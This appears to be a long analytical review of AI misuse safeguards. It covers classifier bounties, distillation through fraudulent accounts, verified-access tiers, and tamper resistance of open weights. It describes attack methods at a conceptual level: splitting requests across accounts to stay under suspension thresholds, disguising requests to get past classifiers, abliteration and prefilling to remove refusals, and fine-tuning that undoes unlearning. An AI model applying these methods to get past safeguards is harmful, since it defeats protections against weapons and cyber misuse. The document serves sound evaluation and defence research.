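Testers who send requests one at a time learn about the classifiers but very little about the other controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous project requires answers to 60 technical questions that a student might also ask. The provider answers every question but assigns each one a risk point, and suspends any account that collects 20 points in a month. A test of single requests finds no violation. In a test with one account, the attacker gets 20 answers before the provider suspends it. But an attacker who splits the questions evenly among five accounts collects only 12 points on each and gets all 60 answers.

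In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that providers can't refuse the individual questions without making the model less useful to legitimate users.

If the provider knew that the five accounts belonged together, it could stop them after 20 points in total. But thirty students on the same course who ask two questions each also collect 60 points. The provider therefore has to judge whether the questions form one harmful project, and a test of that judgement must include innocent groups as well as hostile ones.

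Combining data from several accounts can also reveal a pattern too faint to detect in any one of them. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts match a suspicious template, compared with 3% of the prompts in a coordinated campaign. If each account sends 100 prompts, suspending every account with three or more matches would catch about 58% of the campaign's accounts, but also about 8% of everyone else's. A group of 100 linked accounts would produce about 100 matches if they belonged to ordinary users and 300 if they belonged to the campaign. The standard deviation for ordinary users is about 10, so the campaign's total would be about 20 standard deviations above theirs. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the provider has linked the right accounts, which a careful attacker will try to prevent.

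Such a test evaluates the attacker's whole operation over weeks or months. A useful result might be that testers with 20 accounts and $2,000 completed 70% of a task in 30 days, by which time the provider had suspended six of the accounts.

### Fraudulent accounts on Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

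Anthropic didn't offer commercial access in China, so its eligibility rules already excluded these companies. According to Anthropic, they got in through services that resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The average across all accounts was about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot's average must have been in the thousands, since it used only hundreds of accounts. A strict rate limit would have forced Moonshot to open more accounts, but the reselling services could supply them.

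Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts. Some of these accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

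The case is strong evidence that identity checks and suspensions, as Anthropic then ran them, didn't keep out a determined organisation. It doesn't show what share of such campaigns Anthropic catches, because nobody can count the ones it missed. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, doubts that providers can exclude all copying traffic, because it is such a small part of the total. OpenAI reportedly handled over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, and 16 million would be less than 1% of one day's queries.

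The attribution to the three companies depends on Anthropic's own evidence. Fortune (2026) reported it as an allegation, and TechInformed noted that none of the companies had responded publicly by the time it published. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it had a political interest as well as a commercial one. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

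### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of classifiers on a hosted model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that an untrained person needs reliable help with many steps to build a weapon, so an attack that works on only one question is less worrying.

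They trained the classifiers as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each topic.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invented new attacks.
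4. The team fine-tuned two language models on the results, together with a collection of harmless conversations. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a threshold.

To test the system, Anthropic ran a bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that organises security testing. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could learn which of their answers had passed and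 try once more. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to match that model's full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

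One report appeared to succeed completely, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Other participants exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by producing answers so long that some sentences matched the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the test.

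The system that withstood the bounty was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The paper's better-known figures, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, describe a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but it was not tested in the bounty. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them. When the team applied the improved method to the constitution used in the bounty, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one system was both practical and resistant to thousands of hours of human attack.

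*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's second paper on these classifiers, describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in disguised language that only made sense alongside the prompt. The disguises also made the model less accurate. In tests of two attacks that combined both methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

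The new "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation, so the team put a classifier that needed less computation in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores.

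| System | Attempts by testers | Serious successes | Added computation, compared with the first system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An attack is a serious success if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four attacks on the first system and one on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight. No attack on the final version did so in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty participants didn't find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but more skilled attackers outside the programme did, with automated tools and substantial effort. They might also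 find one for the final version.

The savings in computation are large, but the evidence for greater security is weaker than it appears from the table. At the first system's rate, testers would expect about 3.7 serious successes in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage system's rate, they would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the results barely distinguish that system from the final version. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although people learn from their failures. The team also changed the questions and payments between tests.

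The refusal rates are based on real use. For the final version, Anthropic ran the classifier in the background on a month of traffic and counted what it would have blocked. The rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic it would have wrongly refused.

### Expert time as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compares how long AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. Both systems had safeguards against biological misuse. The experts defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but they needed over seven hours and a new attack to defeat the second's. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

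Progress was much slower outside biology. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single jailbreak time for the model would therefore have been misleading. AISI also found that how well a model resisted attack had little relation to how capable it was, and depended mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences.

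The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the newer GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

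These hours aren't a direct estimate of how long a criminal would need. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, let testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections and enforcement during tests. An outsider would have less information and might lose accounts. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. However, the hours cover only finding an attack, which other people can then reuse. If fifty people use a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find before the provider fixes it, that works out to about eight minutes of expert work per person.

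Automation also makes expert hours a less complete measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For such attacks, the number of queries, the amount of computation and the number of accounts closed matter more than hours.

### Revising a safeguard after release

A provider can make its classifiers less strict after release once it has better evidence. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards. They blocked almost all biology questions because Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

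Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the classifier two months later. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier with new training data. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those with both beneficial and harmful uses. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. In Anthropic's tests, the revision reduced these "fallbacks" in biology by about 85%.

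Patients can now ask about lab results, and students about cells, with fewer interruptions. Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the model is still unusable for much biological research.

A drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the classifier still catches what it should. Suppose the old version caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were justified, and the new one causes 150, an 85% reduction. If all 100 justified fallbacks remain, wrongful ones have dropped from 900 to 50. If only 60 remain, the classifier now misses 40 requests it used to catch. Anthropic published no before-and-after detection rates with the change. A fair retest would measure the rates of wrongful fallbacks and missed requests, and run new attacks against the revised classifier.

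Changing the rules can also reduce false positives without making a classifier better at telling requests apart. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. The reduction came partly from new rules that let users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them.

Willison (2026) drew attention to another set of Fable 5 safeguards, meant to hinder the use of Claude to develop competing models. They make the model less effective without the user being told, rather than visibly refusing. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding the intervention deprives attackers of feedback, but legitimate developers who get worse answers can't report or appeal errors they don't notice. Testers need access to the provider's records to measure these errors.

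### Wider access for trusted users

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering some abilities only to vetted users. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme, which would give users less restrictive cyber safeguards.

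Tiers can also tighten restrictions on users a provider distrusts. OpenAI says Astra can refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The stricter setting has little effect if a flagged user can open a new account without the flag, so tests should include attempts to return under another name.

OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and has run new automated attacks. The company reports in its safety overview that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. These results on the model's behaviour don't show how reliably OpenAI decides who belongs in the trusted group. Measuring that requires a separate count of wrongful approvals and rejections.

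Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program similarly gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

### Does verified access solve the dual-use problem?

Wybitul's 2025 paper argues that access controls based on verified user information can resolve what he calls the dual-use dilemma. Honest researchers and attackers may ask the same question, so a system that relies only on the question will either frustrate the researchers or help the attackers. Attackers can also write a false explanation into the prompt, but a confirmed employer or identity is harder to fake.

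One proposal starts with two tiers. Most content would need no verification, while advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorised person at the institution. A classifier would assign each answer to a tier. If it classified an answer as high-risk with high confidence, the system would refuse an unverified user and explain which credentials they needed. Borderline answers would go through, but the provider would log and review them. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone, including verified users.

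The classifier could be a separate program, as it is today. Wybitul also suggests training small specialist modules inside the model. The system would then check the user's permissions whenever a response required, for example, the virology module. This would avoid relying on a monitor that is less capable than the model itself. Researchers have demonstrated the underlying method only in smaller models.

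Rescorla, writing a year later, thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. He accepts that safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective", but a well-funded attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, even without expertise in AI. The attacker then has to supply the hardware and accept a model slightly less capable than the best. He concludes that governments should concentrate on limiting the harm from misuse.

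The two arguments are mostly about different people. Wybitul's scheme would help researchers backed by an institution and hinder unverified people who want restricted answers from a hosted model. Rescorla is concerned with attackers who don't need the hosted model. They disagree only about attackers who want something that the best hosted models can do and open ones can't. Verification delays these attackers. AISI reported in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of a few months is useful if software makers use it to repair weaknesses, but it doesn't support the claim in Wybitul's title that access controls "will solve" the problem.

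The delay may be shorter for specialised tools. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that AI agents that write software could help people modify or build biological tools for themselves. Refusing someone access to a tool achieves little if they can rebuild it from a published description.

Verification also fails against attackers who have genuine credentials, because confirming who someone is doesn't establish what they intend. A scientist in a state weapons programme may have a university post, and a dishonest employee has a real work address. The copying campaigns against Claude provide some evidence of a related weakness, since fraudulent accounts most often came through the routes Anthropic had set up for legitimate users in education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic responded by tightening verification on all three,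 so genuine students, researchers and founders now face more checks.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model's advanced biology capabilities, and 10 of them have harmful plans. If the provider's vetting rejects 80% of the harmful applicants and 5% of the others, it stops eight attackers and turns away about 500 legitimate researchers. The two attackers it misses get a model with fewer restrictions than the public one. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage those two could do and on whether the provider continues to review what approved users ask.

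The burden is also heavier for some users than others. A researcher at a large university can get a confirmation letter in an afternoon, while an independent security tester or a scientist at a small institute may have nobody to sign one. Wybitul acknowledges that his scheme has drawbacks, including unequal access, loss of privacy and wrongful blocks, and suggests that third-party companies that already check identities should handle verification.

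Privacy is harder to protect when the provider also reviews conversations over time, because the review requires records of them. Anthropic has announced a system for business customers that keeps these records in cloud storage under the customer's control. Anthropic claims this gives customers the same privacy as if nobody had kept the data, while still preventing misuse. An outside test would have to check both claims, including whether reviewers could recognise a task split between two customers, each holding only its own half of the records.

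## Safeguards built into downloadable weights

Identity checks, request caps, classifiers and suspensions all need a provider between the user and the model. Once people can download the weights, only safeguards built into the weights reach every user, and users can modify those safeguards.

### What tamper resistance has to mean

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a safety test after a broad range of strong attacks on its weights. They also require the protected model to remain useful, since a developer could otherwise meet the definition by overwriting the weights with random noise. Finally, they limit the attacker's computing power, because someone with a large share of the computing power used for the original training could build a model without safeguards instead.

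The attacker needs a useful model too, so testers have to measure general ability after the attack as well as before it.

Some safeguards change a model's behaviour, while others are supposed to change what information it contains. A model trained to refuse still contains the information, so an attacker only has to stop it refusing. If a model has never learned how to make a toxin, the attacker has to supply that information, which takes data and probably some expertise. The attacker doesn't need to do this extra work if a safeguard only hides the information.

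### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced, starts from a model with a conventional safeguard. For dangerous biology, this safeguard pushes the model's internal representations of relevant texts towards random values. The developer then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge.
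2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles dangerous material.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Adjust them also to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack. The penalty L_TR is small if the attacked model is still safe, and L_retain is small if the unattacked model still works well. The two λs set how much each penalty counts. The optimisation has two levels. At the inner level, the attacker changes the weights to recover the dangerous ability. At the outer level, the developer looks for starting weights from which the attacker makes little progress.

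Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the model 64 steps later may not be feasible. TAR therefore represents attack(θ) as θ + Δ, where Δ is the attacker's total change, and holds Δ fixed when computing the update to θ.

The choice of penalty strongly affects how well the safeguard works. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

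"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested its method, TAR, with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% without the safeguard and 28.1% with it. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the protected model averaged 35.2%, while a model protected by an earlier unlearning method, RMU, averaged 64.9%. TAR also cut the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals was less effective, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

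### Scrambling knowledge, or never teaching it

Representation Noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no simulated attacker. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the method minimises

(error on ordinary text) − α × (error on harmful answers) + β × (distance between the model's representations of harmful examples and random noise)

One safeguard keeps the model good at ordinary text, makes it worse at producing harmful answers, and scrambles its internal representations of harmful material. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that fast enough training could break the safeguard.

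A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, the filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. They list the study among several in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk.

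The effectiveness of filtering training data seems to depend heavily on how developers do it and what they want to exclude. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can produce more durable safeguards when developers remove whole areas of science or engineering, but not when they target simple tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, or some very narrow scientific topics. One study found that an implementation of filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how to filter knowledge that both attackers and defenders use, as in cybersecurity, and whether a capable model could infer some of the missing material from harmless texts.

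Even perfect filtering wouldn't stop an attacker who has the removed documents from fine-tuning the model on them. Filtering mistakes are also hard to correct, because a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

### The same tests with small changes

Qi and colleagues reran the designers' tests of TAR and RepNoise, with small changes, on the models the designers had released. The TAR figures below are scores on the biology questions, on which unprotected Llama 3 scored about 71%.

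| What changed | Safeguard | Original result | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | At two of three training speeds, the worst run was almost as harmful as the model without RepNoise |
| Five runs with different random seeds | TAR, second release | No recovery in two attacks; about 45% in a third | Above 60% in the most successful run of each attack |
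| A widely used training program | Both | As above | Attacks were generally more successful and more consistent |
| Slightly different training settings | TAR, second release | Not tested | Most of the lost score returned every time |
| Questions in the model's usual chat format | TAR, first release | About 25% before any attack | Above 45% before any attack |

The random seeds mainly changed the order of the training examples. RepNoise's designers had turned off shuffling, so their test gave the same result every time. That result fell within the range Qi and colleagues found, so the original report was accurate but showed only one of many possible outcomes. Tamirisa and colleagues used several seeds, but Qi and colleagues found that TAR's code could override them and leave the examples in the same order. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best model.

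Changing the training program showed that the original attacks had been weaker than they needed to be. The program used to attack RepNoise counted errors on padding, the meaningless filler that makes texts equally long. In the same study, 75% of the test questions appeared in the material used to train and attack the model, so the results showed little about how the safeguard would handle new questions.

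In two of the original attacks on TAR, the first few steps of fine-tuning caused very large changes to the weights, which probably damaged the model and made the attack fail. The changed settings avoided this by using standard ways of keeping training stable, with about the same amount of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their penalty to avoid a defence that acted only in the first few steps, but their safeguard still seems to have depended partly on those steps. Their 26 attacks varied many settings but did not include a combination that an experienced engineer might well try.

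Without modifying the weights, Qi and colleagues put the same questions to the model in the chat format it normally receives from users. The model often replied in free text, and people or GPT-4o extracted the chosen option. The low original score was partly due to the model's inability to answer in one format.

Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second version, trained on cleaner data, and the format no longer made a difference. But this version had other problems that a test confined to dangerous biology would not have revealed. It often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. On one set of harmful requests in other areas, it complied 18.8% of the time, up from 4.3%.

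Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data that did not contain the knowledge the safeguards were meant to remove, to test whether it was gone. After training on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on biology texts that TAR's designers had meant it to remember. This is good evidence that both safeguards had hidden much of the knowledge rather than erased it.

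The original summary of TAR's results made TAR's weak points hard to see. In the version Qi and colleagues examined, the main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same approach and dataset with different settings. Two attacks that changed only a small set of added parameters had already broken the safeguard, but they had little effect on the average. If 26 attacks left the score at 28% and two raised it to 65%, the average would still be below 31%, although any attacker could choose one of the two that work.

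That version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later version, which cites the re-evaluation, claims resistance to only hundreds.

### Longer attacks on more defences

Qi and colleagues examined only two defences, which left open whether others had the same weaknesses. In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and identified two main strategies. Some defences try to stop the attacker from teaching the model harmful behaviour. Others let this happen but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process. All fifteen are designed against limited attacks, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights, but nothing holds attackers to these limits after release.

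The six defences they tested cover both strategies. All 72 protected models were more harmful after extended fine-tuning than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.37 on average, with increases ranging from 0.02 to 0.52. By the end of the fastest attacks on Llama 3.1, the defences made almost no difference, with the six protected models scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected model scoring 0.528.

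The exception was the VAA defence on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.07. But the defended model answered only 43% of general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66% for ordinary Zephyr. With VAA on another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.24 by the end of the fastest attack, while general ability fell from 46% to 26%. An attacker would have gained little from that model, so it would be misleading to count this result as a plain failure of the defence.

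The study ran each attack only once at each speed, on a single dataset, so it probably missed some worse outcomes. It did not test RepNoise or similar methods. VAA's success on Zephyr might also disappear with longer training.

### Attacks that need no training

In the other study of May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined whether attackers need to fine-tune at all. They tested two known methods that involve no training. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing. Prefilling supplies the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

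They focused on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model's general abilities. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers, as a range across three sets of requests.

| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 10–20% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 6–10% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 9–27% | 26–62% |

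The paper summarises its results as a rise in harmful answers from below 10% of requests to between 16% and 96%. The range describes abliteration across several model sizes, and the 16% comes from TAR on a much smaller model. Prefilling alone usually added only a few percentage points. The TAR model was an exception to the starting figure, as it gave harmful answers to 29% of one set of requests before any attack.

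SEAM's trap goes off when an attacker fine-tunes the model, and abliteration doesn't involve fine-tuning. After one abliteration edit, the SEAM model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so it remained nearly as useful to the attacker.

TAR looks stronger, but the evidence is inconsistent. One table in the paper shows that it gave harmful answers to 33% of a set of requests after abliteration, while another shows 77% for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also trained the protected models themselves, so their versions may be weaker than the designers' own. TAR's partial protection also came with a large drop in general knowledge, with the model scoring 47% on a test where ordinary Llama scored 68%.

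The success rates assume a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as successful if any variant worked. When they chose variants in advance using separate requests, ten variants achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. A single variant was much less reliable, with success rates from 8% to 84% against SEAM and from 6% to 40% against TAR.

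They also proposed a defence that simulates abliteration during training. On a small model, it reduced harmful answers after abliteration from 93% to 49%. When it was combined with TAR on Llama 3.1 8B, the model still gave harmful answers 67% of the time after abliteration and 43% after fine-tuning.

### A shared benchmark

Studies of tamper resistance have used different attacks, safety tests and measures of ability, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%.

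Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, and all of them scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Five were protected versions of Llama 3 8B, including TAR, for which they used the weights that the defences' designers had released. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts.

Without the limit on lost ability, some models received high harmfulness scores even though they had lost many of the abilities that would make their answers useful. The limit is based on only 560 questions, but when scores on these dropped by at least 10%, scores on four other tests of ability usually did too.

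The harmfulness score correlated only moderately with other safety tests (0.54 to 0.71), so a different test might rank the models differently. The benchmark also concentrates on refusals. Its tools can test models with filtered pretraining data, but the published comparison does not focus on such models and provides little evidence on whether approaches like *Deep Ignorance* would do better.

### Tampering as a test of other safeguards

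A provider can also tamper with its own model before release to learn how it might fail. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on 64 models. It found that testers who judged a model by its resistance to fine-tuning attacks tended to underestimate how well it would resist input attacks they had not seen.

Fine-tuning tests are useful for hosted models, whose users can send prompts but usually can't change the weights. Nobody can try every possible jailbreak, but the provider can fine-tune a private copy and see what abilities emerge. If fine-tuning restores 60% of a dangerous ability and the best known jailbreak restores 20%, a provider that plans for 60% leaves room for better jailbreaks.

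The estimate reflects a pattern across the models tested, and it may fail for a safeguard that developers trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. With the first TAR model, for example, changing the prompt format alone revealed knowledge that some fine-tuning attacks had failed to recover. Testers should therefore use both tampering and input attacks.

### Is raising the attacker's cost enough?

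Some supporters of these methods accept that a determined attacker will succeed but argue that making the attack harder is still worthwhile. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases.

For the defences tested so far, the increase looks small. Qi and colleagues estimate that their improved attack on TAR took about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. One data-centre processor running at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under 40 minutes, which would cost about $2 at a rental price of $3 an hour. This estimate of operations is approximate and leaves out the time experts spent finding the attack, though other people can now reuse what they found.

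Even a much better safeguard would only have to be removed once, because the modified model could then be shared. Suppose removing it cost $20,000 and 5,000 people wanted the modified model. If each had to pay, most would probably give up. But if one person paid and uploaded the result, the cost would be $4 per user. People already share modified models this way, including the thousands of text models with disabled safeguards mentioned earlier. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

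Sharing an abliterated model is slightly harder than the highest success rates suggest, because each modified copy contains only one variant of the edit. Against SEAM, the best single variant chosen in advance worked on only 8% of one set of requests, but five variants together worked on 90%, and an attacker could upload five copies.

Attackers must repeat their work for each new model a developer releases, but much of their knowledge carries over. Hossain and colleagues used the same nine kinds of attack on all 21 models, and their software searched for suitable settings automatically. The developer must also build the safeguard into each new model, and honest users put up with any loss of quality every time they use it. With TAR, honest users would have a model that is much worse at mathematics, while an attacker who wants only the biology knowledge would have to recover it only once.

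The argument is stronger when the first attacker has a reason not to share the model. Qi and colleagues point out that thieves could steal the weights of a hosted model, and a safeguard inside the weights would then be a last line of defence. A criminal group or government that kept the stolen model to itself would have to pay the full cost of removing the safeguard. Either might easily afford $20,000, so the safeguard would have to be far more expensive to remove than one aimed at casual users.

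Delaying misuse can also be valuable, as with verified access to hosted models. Developers who rely on this argument should estimate the resources needed for the first successful removal and how soon someone is likely to share a copy of the model without the safeguard. How hard it is for the average user to remove the safeguard matters mainly until then, because users can afterward download the shared copy.

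## Ownership marks and usage keys in model weights

Refusals and unlearning are meant to limit what people do with downloaded weights. A developer may also want to control who uses the weights at all. For example, another company might upload the developer's model under a new name. The developer can hide an ownership mark in the weights to support a claim that another model derives from theirs. A model fingerprint supports the same claim using traits that nobody inserted, such as odd answers the model already gives. A usage key is meant to make a copy work only for permitted users.

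Researchers use these names inconsistently. Liu and colleagues note that training a model to give secret answers to secret inputs has been called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". This technique is an ownership mark by the definitions above.

Two disputes from 2024 show when such evidence matters. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-V was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and that its makers eventually withdrew it after outsiders examined its responses. In the other dispute, an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Its developer confirmed that it was a private model shared for early access, but many disputes will have no such confirmation.

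### What someone with the weights can do

| Action | Why it threatens a mark, fingerprint or key |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune | New training may overwrite the secret behaviour or restore a locked model |
| Prune | Deleting weights may delete the ones that carry the mark |
| Merge | Averaging with another model's weights dilutes the mark |
| Distil | A new model trained on the old one's outputs may never learn the secret behaviour |
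| Filter or suppress | A host can refuse suspicious questions or change suspicious answers |
| Claim the model first | A thief can present a rival mark as proof of ownership |

*CTCC* (2025), which proposes a mark that depends on several turns of a conversation, includes most of these attacks in its threat model. People also fine-tune, prune and merge models for ordinary reasons, so a mark can disappear without an attack. Filtering and suppression leave the weights unchanged, so a test that only modifies the weights doesn't cover them.

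### A secret patch in an image classifier

Many ownership marks rely on trigger inputs with chosen answers. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, built one for image classifiers as follows:

1. The developer pastes a secret patch of 6 by 6 random pixels onto 100 training images and gives them all the same label, whatever they show.
2. The developer pastes noisy versions of the patch onto an equal number of images and keeps their correct labels.
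3. The model trains on both sets together with ordinary images, so it learns to react to the exact patch and ignore near copies.
4. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it images with the patch and counts how many get the chosen label.

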